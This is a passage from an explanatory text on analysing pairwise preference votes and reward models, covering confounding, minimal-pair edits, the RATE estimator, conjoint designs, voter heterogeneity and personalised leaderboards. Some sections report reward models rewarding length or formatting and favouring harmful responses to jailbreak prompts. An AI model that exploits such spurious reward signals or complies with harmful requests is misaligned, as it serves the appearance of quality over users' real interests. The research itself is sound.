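The analyst can also calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain a coefficient completely. Suppose that one response in each pair has a hidden advantage that wins a share *w* of votes, and that this is also the response the coefficient favours in a share *q* of pairs. If the measured factor has no effect, the favoured response wins

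*q* × *w* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*)

In the 100-vote example, accuracy is the hidden advantage and both shares are 80%, which gives the observed 68%. The table applies the formula to coefficients from real votes to show how often the favoured response would need to have the hidden advantage.

| Favoured response | Its win rate | If the advantage wins 70% of votes | If it wins 80% | If it wins 90% |
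|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit longer (Arena, 2024) | 56% | 65% of pairs | 60% | 58% |
| More Markdown formatting (Arena) | 59.5% | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| Does not refuse (Arena) | 65.5% | 89% | 76% | 69% |
| Does not emphasise sustainability (Community Alignment) | 67% | 93% | 78% | 71% |

A hidden cause such as thoroughness could easily explain the length coefficient. If more thorough responses win 70% of votes, they need to be the longer ones in only 65% of pairs to account for it. Only a much stronger hidden cause, one that nearly always favours the response that complies, could explain the refusal coefficient.

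An obvious possible confounder for sustainability is whether the response answers the user's question. If answering the question wins 80% of votes, the response without the environmental emphasis would have to be the one that answers it in 78% of pairs to explain the result. Movva and colleagues' examples make this plausible, and an analyst could test it by having people read a few hundred of the pairs and mark which response answers the question.

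## Testing a factor by changing it

An analyst who only observes votes can never be sure that she has measured every confounder. In an experiment, the researcher decides which response has the factor, so hidden causes can't affect which one has it. In the 100-vote example, the longer response was usually the accurate one. Suppose a researcher instead tosses a coin to decide which response in each pair to lengthen, using padding that doesn't change its accuracy. The longer response is now accurate in half the pairs, where it wins 80% of the time, and inaccurate in the rest, where it wins 20%. Its overall win rate is 50%, which correctly shows that length makes no difference. On average, the coin toss also balances every other difference between the responses, including those nobody has thought of.

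The researcher can also edit a single response and have people vote between the two versions. If a list adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the version with the list wins 62% of these votes. If a coin toss instead decides which of two responses gets the list, and only one of them is accurate, the response with the list wins 87% of the time when it is the accurate one and 29% when it is not, or 58% on average. Comparing two versions of one response is a more sensitive test of whether voters care about lists, but the 58% is a better guide to how many votes a list would gain against a competitor's response.

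### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two responses that differ in only one factor. Formatting suits this method because a researcher can remove bold type without changing a word. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took responses that seven open language models had written to Arena prompts. For each of six patterns, they made 200 pairs by removing the pattern from responses that had it. GPT-4 Turbo and six other automatic judges, most of them reward models, then chose between the versions. The table shows how often four of the judges preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half a win.

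| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so lists and emojis may have no effect on ArmoRM's scores. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several biases. Bold type helps a response less with OffsetBias than with FsfairX, but lists help more.

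When two responses have the same content, a consistent judge with a very slight preference for bold type will choose the bold one nearly every time, so the 89.5% win rate doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo gives bold a lot of weight. Zhang and colleagues found better evidence of its weight in cases where bold type led GPT-4 to prefer the response with worse content. The figure for links is harder to interpret than the one for bold, because removing a link removes information.

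No person voted on these edited pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe people as strongly biased towards certain formats too, but their evidence is observational. In 49,865 Arena votes, 7.6% of winning responses and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold type. Better language models may use more bold, which could explain the difference even if voters don't prefer bold.

### Checking coefficients against minimal pairs

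Minimal pairs can also show whether coefficients from ordinary comparisons are right. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two numbers, first names or fictional cities they preferred. For each kind of item, they presented 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 choices. They used logistic regression to predict the choices from properties such as a number's size or a name's recent popularity. They then built new pairs that differed in one property and were as similar as possible in the others.

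The regression predicted the results well. For numbers, the correlation between predicted and actual win rates was 0.94, and the average error was 5 percentage points. For names, the correlation was 0.88 and the average error was 8 points. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on coefficients, but the test was easy because a number has few properties that could plausibly matter, and the regression included many of them. A chatbot's response has far more such properties, and an analyst measures only a few.

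Unadjusted win rates can be misleading. Multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of the ordinary comparisons, depending on the language model, but won 81% to 85% of the minimal pairs. One likely reason for the difference is that multiples of ten are never prime, and the language models tended to prefer primes.

Even the second figure does not isolate the effect of being a multiple of ten, because no two numbers can differ in that property alone. Any even number that is also a multiple of five is a multiple of ten, so comparing 40 with 42 also changes whether the number is a multiple of five, and comparing 40 with 45 also changes whether it is even.

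### Rewriting a response twice

Researchers cannot make a response less friendly by deleting symbols. They can ask a language model to make only that change, but it usually changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o corrected typos without being asked.

A rewrite meant to change one factor can change others too. One demonstration used a factor that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The reward model FsfairX gave a reward of −7.6 to a misspelled review that began with "It". GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that the vowel lowers the reward by 2.0, enough for the BTL formula to predict an 88% win rate for the new version. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with "It" again. The spelling stayed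 correct and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives the vowel an effect of zero.

This is the idea behind RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Let *R* be the reward and *y* the original response. A plus sign means that the language model rewrote the text to have the factor, and a minus sign that it rewrote the text to lack it, so *y*₊₋ is a response that gained the factor and then lost it. Each response gives one estimate of the factor's effect:

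- If *y* lacks the factor: effect = *R*(*y*₊) − *R*(*y*₊₋)
- If *y* has the factor: effect = *R*(*y*₋₊) − *R*(*y*₋)

RATE is the average of these effects over all responses. Researchers can also average the effects separately for responses that have the factor and responses that lack it, since adding the factor may matter more or less than removing it. The naive estimate is the average reward of the original responses with the factor minus the average reward of those without it.

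Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen forum answers that GPT-4o rewrote for length, with their rewards from ArmoRM. One carelessly typed answer about video games scored 0.117. The longer version scored 0.155, but when GPT-4o shortened it again, it still scored 0.147. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than length, probably tidier writing. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect of length, but the three calculations already give very different results:

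| Method | Effect of length in the eight examples |
|---|---|
| Naive: long originals minus short originals | 0.014 |
| One rewrite: original against rewrite | 0.019 |
| RATE: rewrite against rewrite of the rewrite | 0.002 |

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o corrected typos only when lengthening a response, a long response with typos would keep them when shortened and lose them when lengthened again, and RATE would count the effect of the correction as an effect of length. The second assumption is that the unintended changes add the same amount to the reward whether or not the factor is present. This would fail if typos lowered the reward more in long responses than in short ones.

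To test the method, Reber and colleagues added more and more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero. They also estimated the effect of length on a program that rates how positive a text is, which should ignore length. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the naive estimate rose sharply, while the RATE estimate again stayed near zero.

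For reward models in actual use, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

That conclusion applies only to reward models. A reward model's scores may miss something voters like, or rise with something voters never noticed. The same design could work with voters, who would choose between *y*₊ and *y*₊₋ without seeing the original. Using voters would cost far more, because a reward model can score thousands of texts almost for free. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to produce both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

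Researchers also have to read the rewrites, because some factors make no sense for some responses. When GPT-4o had to turn a neutral question about folding clothes back into a negative one, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

### Testing explanations by editing

RATE tests a factor that the researcher chose. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to test explanations that a language model proposes. The language model is given two responses and told which one the reward model scored higher, and it suggests behaviours that might account for the difference, such as giving instructions in ordered steps. A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour should raise the reward and removing it should lower it.

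He and colleagues tested three explanations for each of 300 pairs. When GPT-4o proposed the explanations, both edits had the predicted effect for 35% to 38% of them, depending on the reward model. The figure was 38% to 48% when the explanations came from smaller language models that the researchers had trained on the results of earlier edits. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, both would have the predicted effect for about 25% of explanations.

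The explanations were much better at predicting which response had the higher reward. For FsfairX, those from one trained language model were right 92% of the time, but only 48% passed both edits. Part of the gap arises because the language model was told which response had scored higher before it wrote the explanation. Some edits may also have failed to change the behaviour cleanly. Even so, an explanation that fits the scores is weak evidence of what produced them.

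### Changing several factors at once

Measuring how voters trade one factor against another requires changing several factors at once. Political scientists often do this with conjoint experiments, in which researchers randomly assign the attributes of two profiles and people choose between them. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto, 2014) explains how to interpret such experiments. In one of its examples, Americans chose between two hypothetical immigrants who differed in nine attributes, such as education, profession and country of origin.

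They defined the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in a profile's chance of winning when one attribute changes. For a list in a chatbot's response, it is

AMCE = average of [P(the response wins with a list) − P(the response wins without one)]

The average covers every combination of the response's other attributes and all the opponent's attributes, with each combination weighted by how often it appears in the experiment. If the researcher randomises each attribute independently, the AMCE of a list is the win rate of responses with a list minus the win rate of responses without one. The method assumes that a voter's choice does not depend on the pairs she saw earlier or on which response comes first.

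Suppose lists add 0.5 to the log-odds and accuracy adds 1.39, and the researcher assigns each to half the responses at random. Responses with a list win 55% of their votes and those without win 45%, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of lists is 10 percentage points. If every response were accurate, it would be 12 points, even with the same voter preferences. The AMCE therefore depends on the mix of responses as well as on the voters. It also averages over voters who disagree. A logistic regression on the same votes would give coefficients free of confounding, because the attributes are assigned at random, and those coefficients would depend less on the mix of responses if the model fits.

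### Errors, length and grammar

Researchers can assign an immigrant's profession and country independently, but a response is continuous text, so someone has to write a version for each combination of factors. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, with versions of about 100 and 50 words for each kind, and they corrected the answers that did not follow the instructions. For a question about coping with stress, an answer with minor errors recommended sleeping for ten hours, and one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

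Comparing all 12 versions in both orders for every question takes 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji gave them to 377 crowd workers, to GPT-4 and to another language model, Claude-1. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. These are the Elo ratings:

| Answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short | GPT-4, long | GPT-4, short |
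|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 | 1482 | 1096 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 | 1415 | 988 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 | 1206 | 851 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 | 861 | 710 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 | 1213 | 824 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 | 771 | 582 |

Wu and Aji's conclusion that judges rate answers with factual errors above those that are too short or ungrammatical is true only of some judges and some errors. Crowd workers gave a long answer with several major errors a 55-point lead over a short correct one, which means a 58% chance of winning, but only a 10-point lead over a long ungrammatical one, which means a 51% chance. Experts preferred both the short correct answer and the ungrammatical one to the answer with major errors. GPT-4 preferred the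 answer with major errors to the ungrammatical one, but not to the short correct one.

The design combines length with every kind of answer, so we can compare the effects of length and errors directly. For the crowd, halving the length lowers an answer's score by 92 points on average, and several major errors lower it by 50. For the experts, the drops are 154 and 234 points. Crowd workers probably gave major errors less weight relative to length than the experts did, because more careless voting alone would have shrunk both effects in the same proportion. The expert figures are rough, since each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons and the gap between two versions has a margin of error of around 150 points.

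The effect of length also depends on the rest of the answer. For GPT-4, the longer version leads by 427 points (an implied win rate of 92%) when both versions have one minor error, but by only 151 points (70%) when both have several major errors. A study that used only answers with several major errors would have found a much smaller effect of length.

GPT-4 wrote each answer separately instead of editing one original, so the answers are not minimal pairs. A short answer may give different advice from the long one, or less advice. Some of these differences average out over 40 questions, but short answers will still tend to be less complete.

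### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of responses with hidden instructions. They told five language models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Other instructions were to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers gave 7,200 judgements on 1,500 responses, seeing two at a time but scoring each from 1 to 5 instead of voting. One group rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity.

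Responses written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores. The more surprising result concerns factual errors. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the responses themselves and compared their findings with the crowd's:

| Hidden instruction | Responses the crowd marked as containing a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
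| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd marked the fewest errors in the responses where the researchers found the most. A confident tone seems to make readers less likely to notice mistakes. The researchers' percentages come from at most about 60 responses per instruction, so the increase from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. The fall in the crowd's percentages is more certain because it comes from several times as many responses.

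Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make the remaining answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The table leaves out refusals, which can introduce another bias. If the language models refused the hardest questions, the remaining cautious answers were to easier ones. Hosking and colleagues report that including refusals did not significantly change their conclusions.

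Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this is not an experimental result. Readers may like assertive responses, or good responses may seem more assertive. Raters also judged how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and this wording may have raised the correlation because a persuasive response is usually a good one.

### Factors that cannot change alone

Some factors cannot be changed without changing something else about the response. For example, cutting a recipe with eight necessary steps to two sentences makes it incomplete. Adding 100 words means adding either information or padding, and voters may react to these in opposite ways. An experiment can measure the effect of either one, but length has no effect apart from what the words say. A length coefficient estimated from observed votes mixes the two effects in proportions that depend on the responses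 compared.

The instruction to the editor therefore defines the factor. As Reber and colleagues point out, making a response "more helpful" is a different change from making it "more helpful, with additional relevant information". A study that reports an effect of helpfulness should print the instruction and some of the rewrites, so that readers can see what changed.

### Effects without a mechanism

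An experiment that shows a factor wins votes does not show why. Asking voters is not enough to find out, partly because their overall opinion of a response affects what they report about it. Hosking and colleagues showed some annotators a response to the wrong prompt, which should make it less relevant but not less factually accurate. The annotators still marked more factual errors in it. Asking can also change the judgement itself. Annotators who checked for errors first gave quality scores that were more closely related to those errors.

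Another experiment can sometimes narrow down the mechanism. When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to judge accuracy alone, short correct answers were rated 963 and short answers with several major errors were rated 955. The workers evidently missed the errors, so their earlier votes do not show that they tolerate false information. Similarly, a researcher could add the same error to a response with a list and to one without. If the response with the list lost fewer votes, the list probably makes mistakes harder to notice.

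### Arena's randomised trials

In 2024 LMSYS announced plans to run randomised trials of style on Arena. If it has run them, they have not led to any logged change in Arena's length and formatting factors, and Arena's style control still relies on coefficients fitted to observed votes.

Formatting would be the easiest factor to test. The site could display a random sample of responses without their headings, lists and bold type, without changing the words. For an effect as small as 0.031, the coefficient for lists in 2024, it would take about 16,000 votes for a 95% interval to exclude zero, and Arena has collected more than nine million.

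## Differences between voters and between settings

Even a perfect experiment gives one coefficient for all voters, and that coefficient may not describe any of them. Suppose that 60% of voters mildly prefer lists and 40% strongly prefer prose. Each voter chooses once between two responses that differ only in whether they use a list.

| Voters | Share of voters | Coefficient for lists | Votes won by the list |
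|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer lists | 60% | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| Strongly prefer prose | 40% | −2 | 11.9% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.38 | 40.7% |

The pooled coefficient is −0.38, the log-odds of 40.7%. It correctly predicts that a randomly chosen voter will probably vote for prose. But 60% of people prefer lists, so the coefficient's sign doesn't show which format most people prefer. The pooled coefficient also differs from the average of the individual coefficients, which is −0.56.

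A strong preference counts for more than a mild one, but its effect is limited. If the 40% who prefer prose never voted for a list, the list would still win 36% of votes. Voters also count in proportion to how often they vote. If those who prefer prose voted twice as often as the others, the list's share would fall to 32% and the coefficient to −0.73, even with everyone's preferences unchanged. An analyst who knows which votes came from the same person can give each voter equal weight.

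### The dispute over conjoint experiments

Political scientists have argued about the same problem. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, criticise the common practice of reading the average marginal component effect (AMCE) as a majority preference. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reproduces their example, in which five people rank four candidates:

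| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party. If all five vote on all six pairs of candidates, though, women get 16 of the 30 votes and men get 14, so the AMCE of being a man is −6.7 percentage points. The three who prefer men care more about party, so they join the other two, who care more about gender and prefer women, in voting for the Republican woman over the Democratic man. Men lose that contest 5 to 0 and win the other three contests against women 3 to 2.

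Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, who had introduced the AMCE, replied with Kirk Bansak that it measures an attribute's average effect on vote share, which is what most election researchers want to know. They also defended counting how strongly people feel. For example, nearly all right-handed voters might prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but candidates differ in so many more important ways that this preference would change hardly any votes. Imai concludes that the two sides agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about which quantity is useful, and that the answer depends on the application.

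In the opening example, a developer who wants to win votes on a leaderboard should use prose, because it gets the larger share of votes, while one who wants a default format that suits the most people should use lists, because 60% of voters prefer them. But the developer can't learn that 60% from the pooled votes, which would look the same if every voter had a coefficient of −0.38.

### Pooled votes and the Borda count

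Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a BTL fit to pooled votes ranks responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates, if there are unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs and each response has its own score. This holds even when the votes depend on "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the fitted model, such as who the voter is or what instructions she received.

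Maximum likelihood fits the scores so that each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so a response that wins more must have a higher score.

The BTL ranking may not be the one the majority would choose. Suppose 51 voters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 51 to 49. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 74.5% and A's is only 51%. The BTL fit puts B 0.71 above A and predicts that B wins 67% of the votes between them, but it actually wins 49%.

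Voters can also exploit this rule. If the 51 who like A best vote for C over B, despite preferring B, the average win rates become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, which puts A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences when developers train on pooled votes.

The Borda ranking can also differ from a ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information benefits the 20% of users with low incomes by 10 points and inconveniences everyone else by 1 point. The average benefit is +1.2 points, but the response with the information wins only 20% of votes, so mentioning the grant has a coefficient of −1.39. They also prove that no method can reliably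 recover average benefits from votes alone.

Even when voters disagree, the BTL scores rank responses by their average value if voters' departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. A factor such as humour probably breaks this condition, because people disagree more about jokes than about plain answers.

The theorem does not apply exactly to a regression on a few factors, because such a regression can't match every response's win rate. But when the two responses in each pair differ only in one yes-or-no factor, as in the lists example, the coefficient is likewise the log-odds of an average win rate.

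Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real case of hidden context, the combined helpfulness and harmlessness votes in HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness votes, one on the harmlessness votes and one on both, then gave each model pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%.

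To detect hidden context without knowing what it is, they trained reward models that give each response a range of values instead of one score. They calculated how much of the total variation in value came from differences between the responses' average values. In one version of the method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but 53% for the combined votes. A low share is a useful warning, but it does not prove that voters disagree, because careless voting would also lower it.

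### The same factor in different datasets

The same factor can have a positive coefficient in one dataset and a negative one in another. Movva and colleagues wrote 12 fairly general factors and took 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets. They had a language model mark which response in each pair had more of each factor, then estimated the change in win rate associated with each factor, with length held equal.

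| Factor | Raises the win rate in | Lowers it in |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of substantive advice | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Arena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Some preferences were more consistent. Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting tended to win everywhere.

Noisier voting can't explain these reversals, since noise shrinks coefficients without changing their sign. But the reversals could occur even if Reddit's users and Anthropic's annotators had the same sense of humour, because the jokes themselves differ. The people who post jokes on Reddit may be funnier than the language models that wrote the HH-RLHF responses. Suppose all voters give a good joke a coefficient of 0.5 and a bad one −0.5. In a dataset where 80% of the jokes are good, jokes win 57% of votes, which gives a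 coefficient of 0.30. In a dataset where only 20% are good, jokes win 43% and the coefficient is −0.30.

The prompts and instructions differ as well. A joke may suit a casual Reddit thread but not a request for help with a medical problem. To find out whether the voters themselves differ, researchers would have to show both groups the same prompts and responses.

Movva and colleagues warn against mixing datasets without checking for such conflicts. If a developer combined equal numbers of votes from the two invented datasets, the coefficient for jokes would be zero, even though every voter cares about jokes. She might then wrongly conclude that voters don't care about them.

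### Separate coefficients for prompts and groups

If the analyst knows what distinguishes the votes, she can estimate separate coefficients by adding an interaction, which is a factor difference multiplied by a label:

log-odds that A beats B = coefficient × difference + extra coefficient × difference × label + …

For example, if the label is 1 for coding prompts and 0 for all others, the first coefficient applies to the other prompts, and the sum of the two coefficients applies to coding prompts.

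Interactions with prompt type can change what a developer should do. In the opening example, 60% of voters mildly preferred lists and 40% strongly preferred prose. The pooled votes would look the same if all voters mildly preferred lists on 60% of prompts and strongly preferred prose on the rest. The developer would then not have to choose between groups of people, because a chatbot could use lists only on the prompts where voters prefer them.

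Estimating an interaction requires only one vote per voter, but it requires more votes overall than estimating a single coefficient. If the two responses in every pair differ by one unit of the factor and the contests are fairly even, about 400 votes give a margin of error of 0.2 around one coefficient. The same margin around the difference between two prompt types requires about 1,500 votes, half from each type.

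Movva and colleagues used interaction terms to compare groups of Community Alignment voters. Preferences between lists and prose differed by age, education and gender, with p-values below 0.00001. With so many votes, these p-values are good evidence that the groups differ, but not that they differ much.

### A coefficient for each voter

The groups recorded in the data explain only part of how voters differ. When the data show which votes came from the same person, the analyst can estimate a coefficient for each voter. Movva and colleagues did this with a random-slopes model, which assumes that voters' coefficients for a factor follow a normal distribution. They first fitted a separate regression for each voter, then estimated how much more the coefficients varied than they would by chance.

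Voters differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. The average coefficient for paragraphs was −0.37, and the standard deviation between voters was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. The model estimates that 18% of voters prefer paragraphs. Emphasis on outdoor activities had an average of −0.02 and a standard deviation of only 0.07. The low standard deviation shows that the average is close to zero because hardly any voters cared about this feature, not because opposing preferences cancelled out.

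The 18% comes from the fitted normal distribution, not from a count of voters. A normal distribution always includes some values on the other side of zero, even if no voter has one. If everyone preferred lists equally but some people voted more carelessly, their coefficients would differ in size but all have the same sign. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the variation in the paragraphs coefficient, where the standard deviation is larger than the average. It is harder to rule out for sustainability, where the standard deviation is smaller. Careless voters would have small coefficients for every factor, so checking whether the same voters have small coefficients throughout would help test this explanation.

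A single person's votes usually give a very uncertain coefficient, so analysts use shrinkage, which pulls it towards the average for all voters. The weight on her own votes is approximately

weight = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

where *τ* is the standard deviation between voters and *s* is the standard error of her own coefficient. In fairly even contests, *s* is about 2/√*n* after *n* votes, if the factor is measured in standard deviations. Suppose a voter picks the response in paragraphs in 12 of 16 votes between paragraphs and lists. Her own votes imply a coefficient of 1.10, but they get a weight of only 41%, and the shrunken estimate is about 0.2. If she had picked paragraphs in 120 of 160 votes, it would be about 0.9.

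The less voters differ on a factor, the more votes each person must cast before her own votes count as much as the average:

| Factor | Standard deviation between voters | Votes per voter for equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | 0.42 | 23 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | 0.22 | 83 |
| Emphasis on outdoor activities | 0.07 | about 800 |

Movva and colleagues tested whether fitting coefficients to individual voters improves predictions. They personalised only the coefficient for paragraphs versus lists, using between one and 16 of a voter's conversations, and predicted the voter's choices in the rest. With 16 conversations, the AUC rose by 1.1%, a small gain, but one that came from a single factor. When they used few conversations, choosing those whose responses differed most in format improved the predictions. Community Alignment has too few votes per person to estimate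 many individual coefficients at once.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Voters may also fall into a few distinct groups without anyone having recorded who belongs to which. A mixture model estimates the size of each group together with its coefficients. For two groups, it gives the probability that A beats B as

*w* × (A's win rate in group 1) + (1 − *w*) × (A's win rate in group 2)

where *w* is group 1's share of the voters and each win rate follows the BTL formula. Fang and colleagues, in their survey of the BTL model, call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

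The lists example shows why. It has three unknowns, which are the share of voters in one group and the rate at which each group picks the list. One vote per voter gives only the list's overall win rate, 41%. Two votes per voter also show how often the same person picks the list twice, which is 22% of the time, compared with 17% if all voters were alike. The gap shows that voters differ. But two votes per voter can't determine the groups' sizes and rates, because an even split between people who pick lists 64% and 17% of the time would give the same two percentages.

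Three votes per voter do determine the answer:

| Times a voter picks the list | All voters alike | Even split (64% and 17%) | True groups (60% and 12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 20.9% | 30.7% | 31.2% |
| 1 of 3 | 42.9% | 30.0% | 28.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 29.5% | 25.8% | 27.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 6.7% | 13.5% | 12.9% |

The last two columns are so similar that, with three votes per voter, an analyst would need about 1,800 voters for a one-in-two chance of telling them apart. With fewer voters, the analyst could not say whether most voters prefer lists or exactly half do. In general, separating *K* groups by a single win rate takes at least 2*K* − 1 votes per voter on comparable pairs, but votes beyond that minimum help a lot. After 20 votes, a typical voter in the larger group has picked the list 12 times and one in the smaller group twice, so it is usually clear which group a voter belongs to.

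With many language models, single votes may in principle be enough to determine a mixture of BTL models. For five language models, a mixture of two BTL models has nine unknowns (four score gaps in each group and the groups' relative size), and there are ten pairs, each with a win rate. For four, there are seven unknowns and only six win rates, so the votes can't determine the mixture. Even with five or more, the evidence for two groups comes from how the pooled win rates depart from a single BTL model, and an unmeasured factor could cause similar departures.

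### Rankings for individual users

If voters differ enough, a single leaderboard may be a poor guide for many of them. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked up to 20 language models separately for each of 115 Arena users. These were the users with at least 25 votes, out of 13,383 users in the dataset, and they had written an average of 59 different prompts each. The researchers then measured each ranking's correlation with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

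| Method | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 0.04 | −0.55 | 0.75 |
| Elo | 0.43 | −0.32 | 0.90 |

In the BTL rankings, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a language model.

The correlations are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look, because they would be well below 1 even if all users had identical preferences. With 59 votes among 20 language models, each one appears in only about six votes. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about 120 Elo points, identical users would have an average correlation of very roughly 0.65 with 59 votes and 0.5 with 25. The Elo figure of 0.43 is not far below that. Gârbacea and colleagues do not compare their results with such a baseline.

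The BTL figure from the same votes is much lower, at 0.04. The researchers suggest that Elo smooths individual rankings towards the overall one. However, each user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with her own votes, so the agreement in the Elo rankings must come from those votes. A more likely reason for the low BTL figure is that maximum likelihood works badly with so few votes per language model, and may give some models no finite score.

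Users also ask about different things, so someone who mostly wants code may rank language models differently from someone who wants stories, even if the two would agree on every pair of responses. When Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' rankings from their topics and writing style, the average error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for BTL than when they predicted the average ranking for everyone. They tested this on only 18 users and chose the design of the prediction models based on results for those same users, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

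A fairer test of personal taste would randomly split each user's votes in half and rank the language models separately in each half. If a user's two rankings agree with each other more than with rankings from other people who asked similar questions, that user's preferences really do differ from theirs.

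## Using and reporting the coefficients

A developer can use a coefficient without knowing whether the factor caused any votes, because a reward model learns to predict votes and can learn from anything that predicts them. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features affect people's preferences, but that a model can learn a feature even if it isn't a cause.

In the 100-vote example, longer responses won more often only because they were usually the accurate ones. A reward model that can detect length but cannot check facts will learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained on its scores will write longer responses. The developer can anticipate this from the length coefficient of 0.75, even though it misstates what voters want. Adding accuracy labels to the regression lowers the coefficient to zero. That correctly describes the voters, but it would falsely reassure the developer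 about the reward model, which does not have those labels. To predict whether a reward model will learn to reward length, the analyst should control only for properties that the model can detect.

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF votes, for example, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win-rate change of −14 points. Voters may have wanted an answer where one was possible, but a reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalise all uncertainty. Movva and colleagues note that this fits an earlier finding that training on HH-RLHF makes language models more overconfident.

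A coefficient shows what a reward model may pick up in training. To find out what the model has learned, the developer has to test it, for example by having it score edited responses.

### Relabelling votes

Movva and colleagues used their refusal feature to change what a reward model learns. They reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs with the largest values of this feature, where the winning response had often complied with a harmful request. They trained a small reward model on the modified data and tested it on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would score 25%.

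Trained on the original votes, the reward model scored 8.9% on the safety questions, so it had learned to favour unsafe responses. Reversing 1,000 votes raised its score to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects, such as maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The improvement is large for so few changes, though the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

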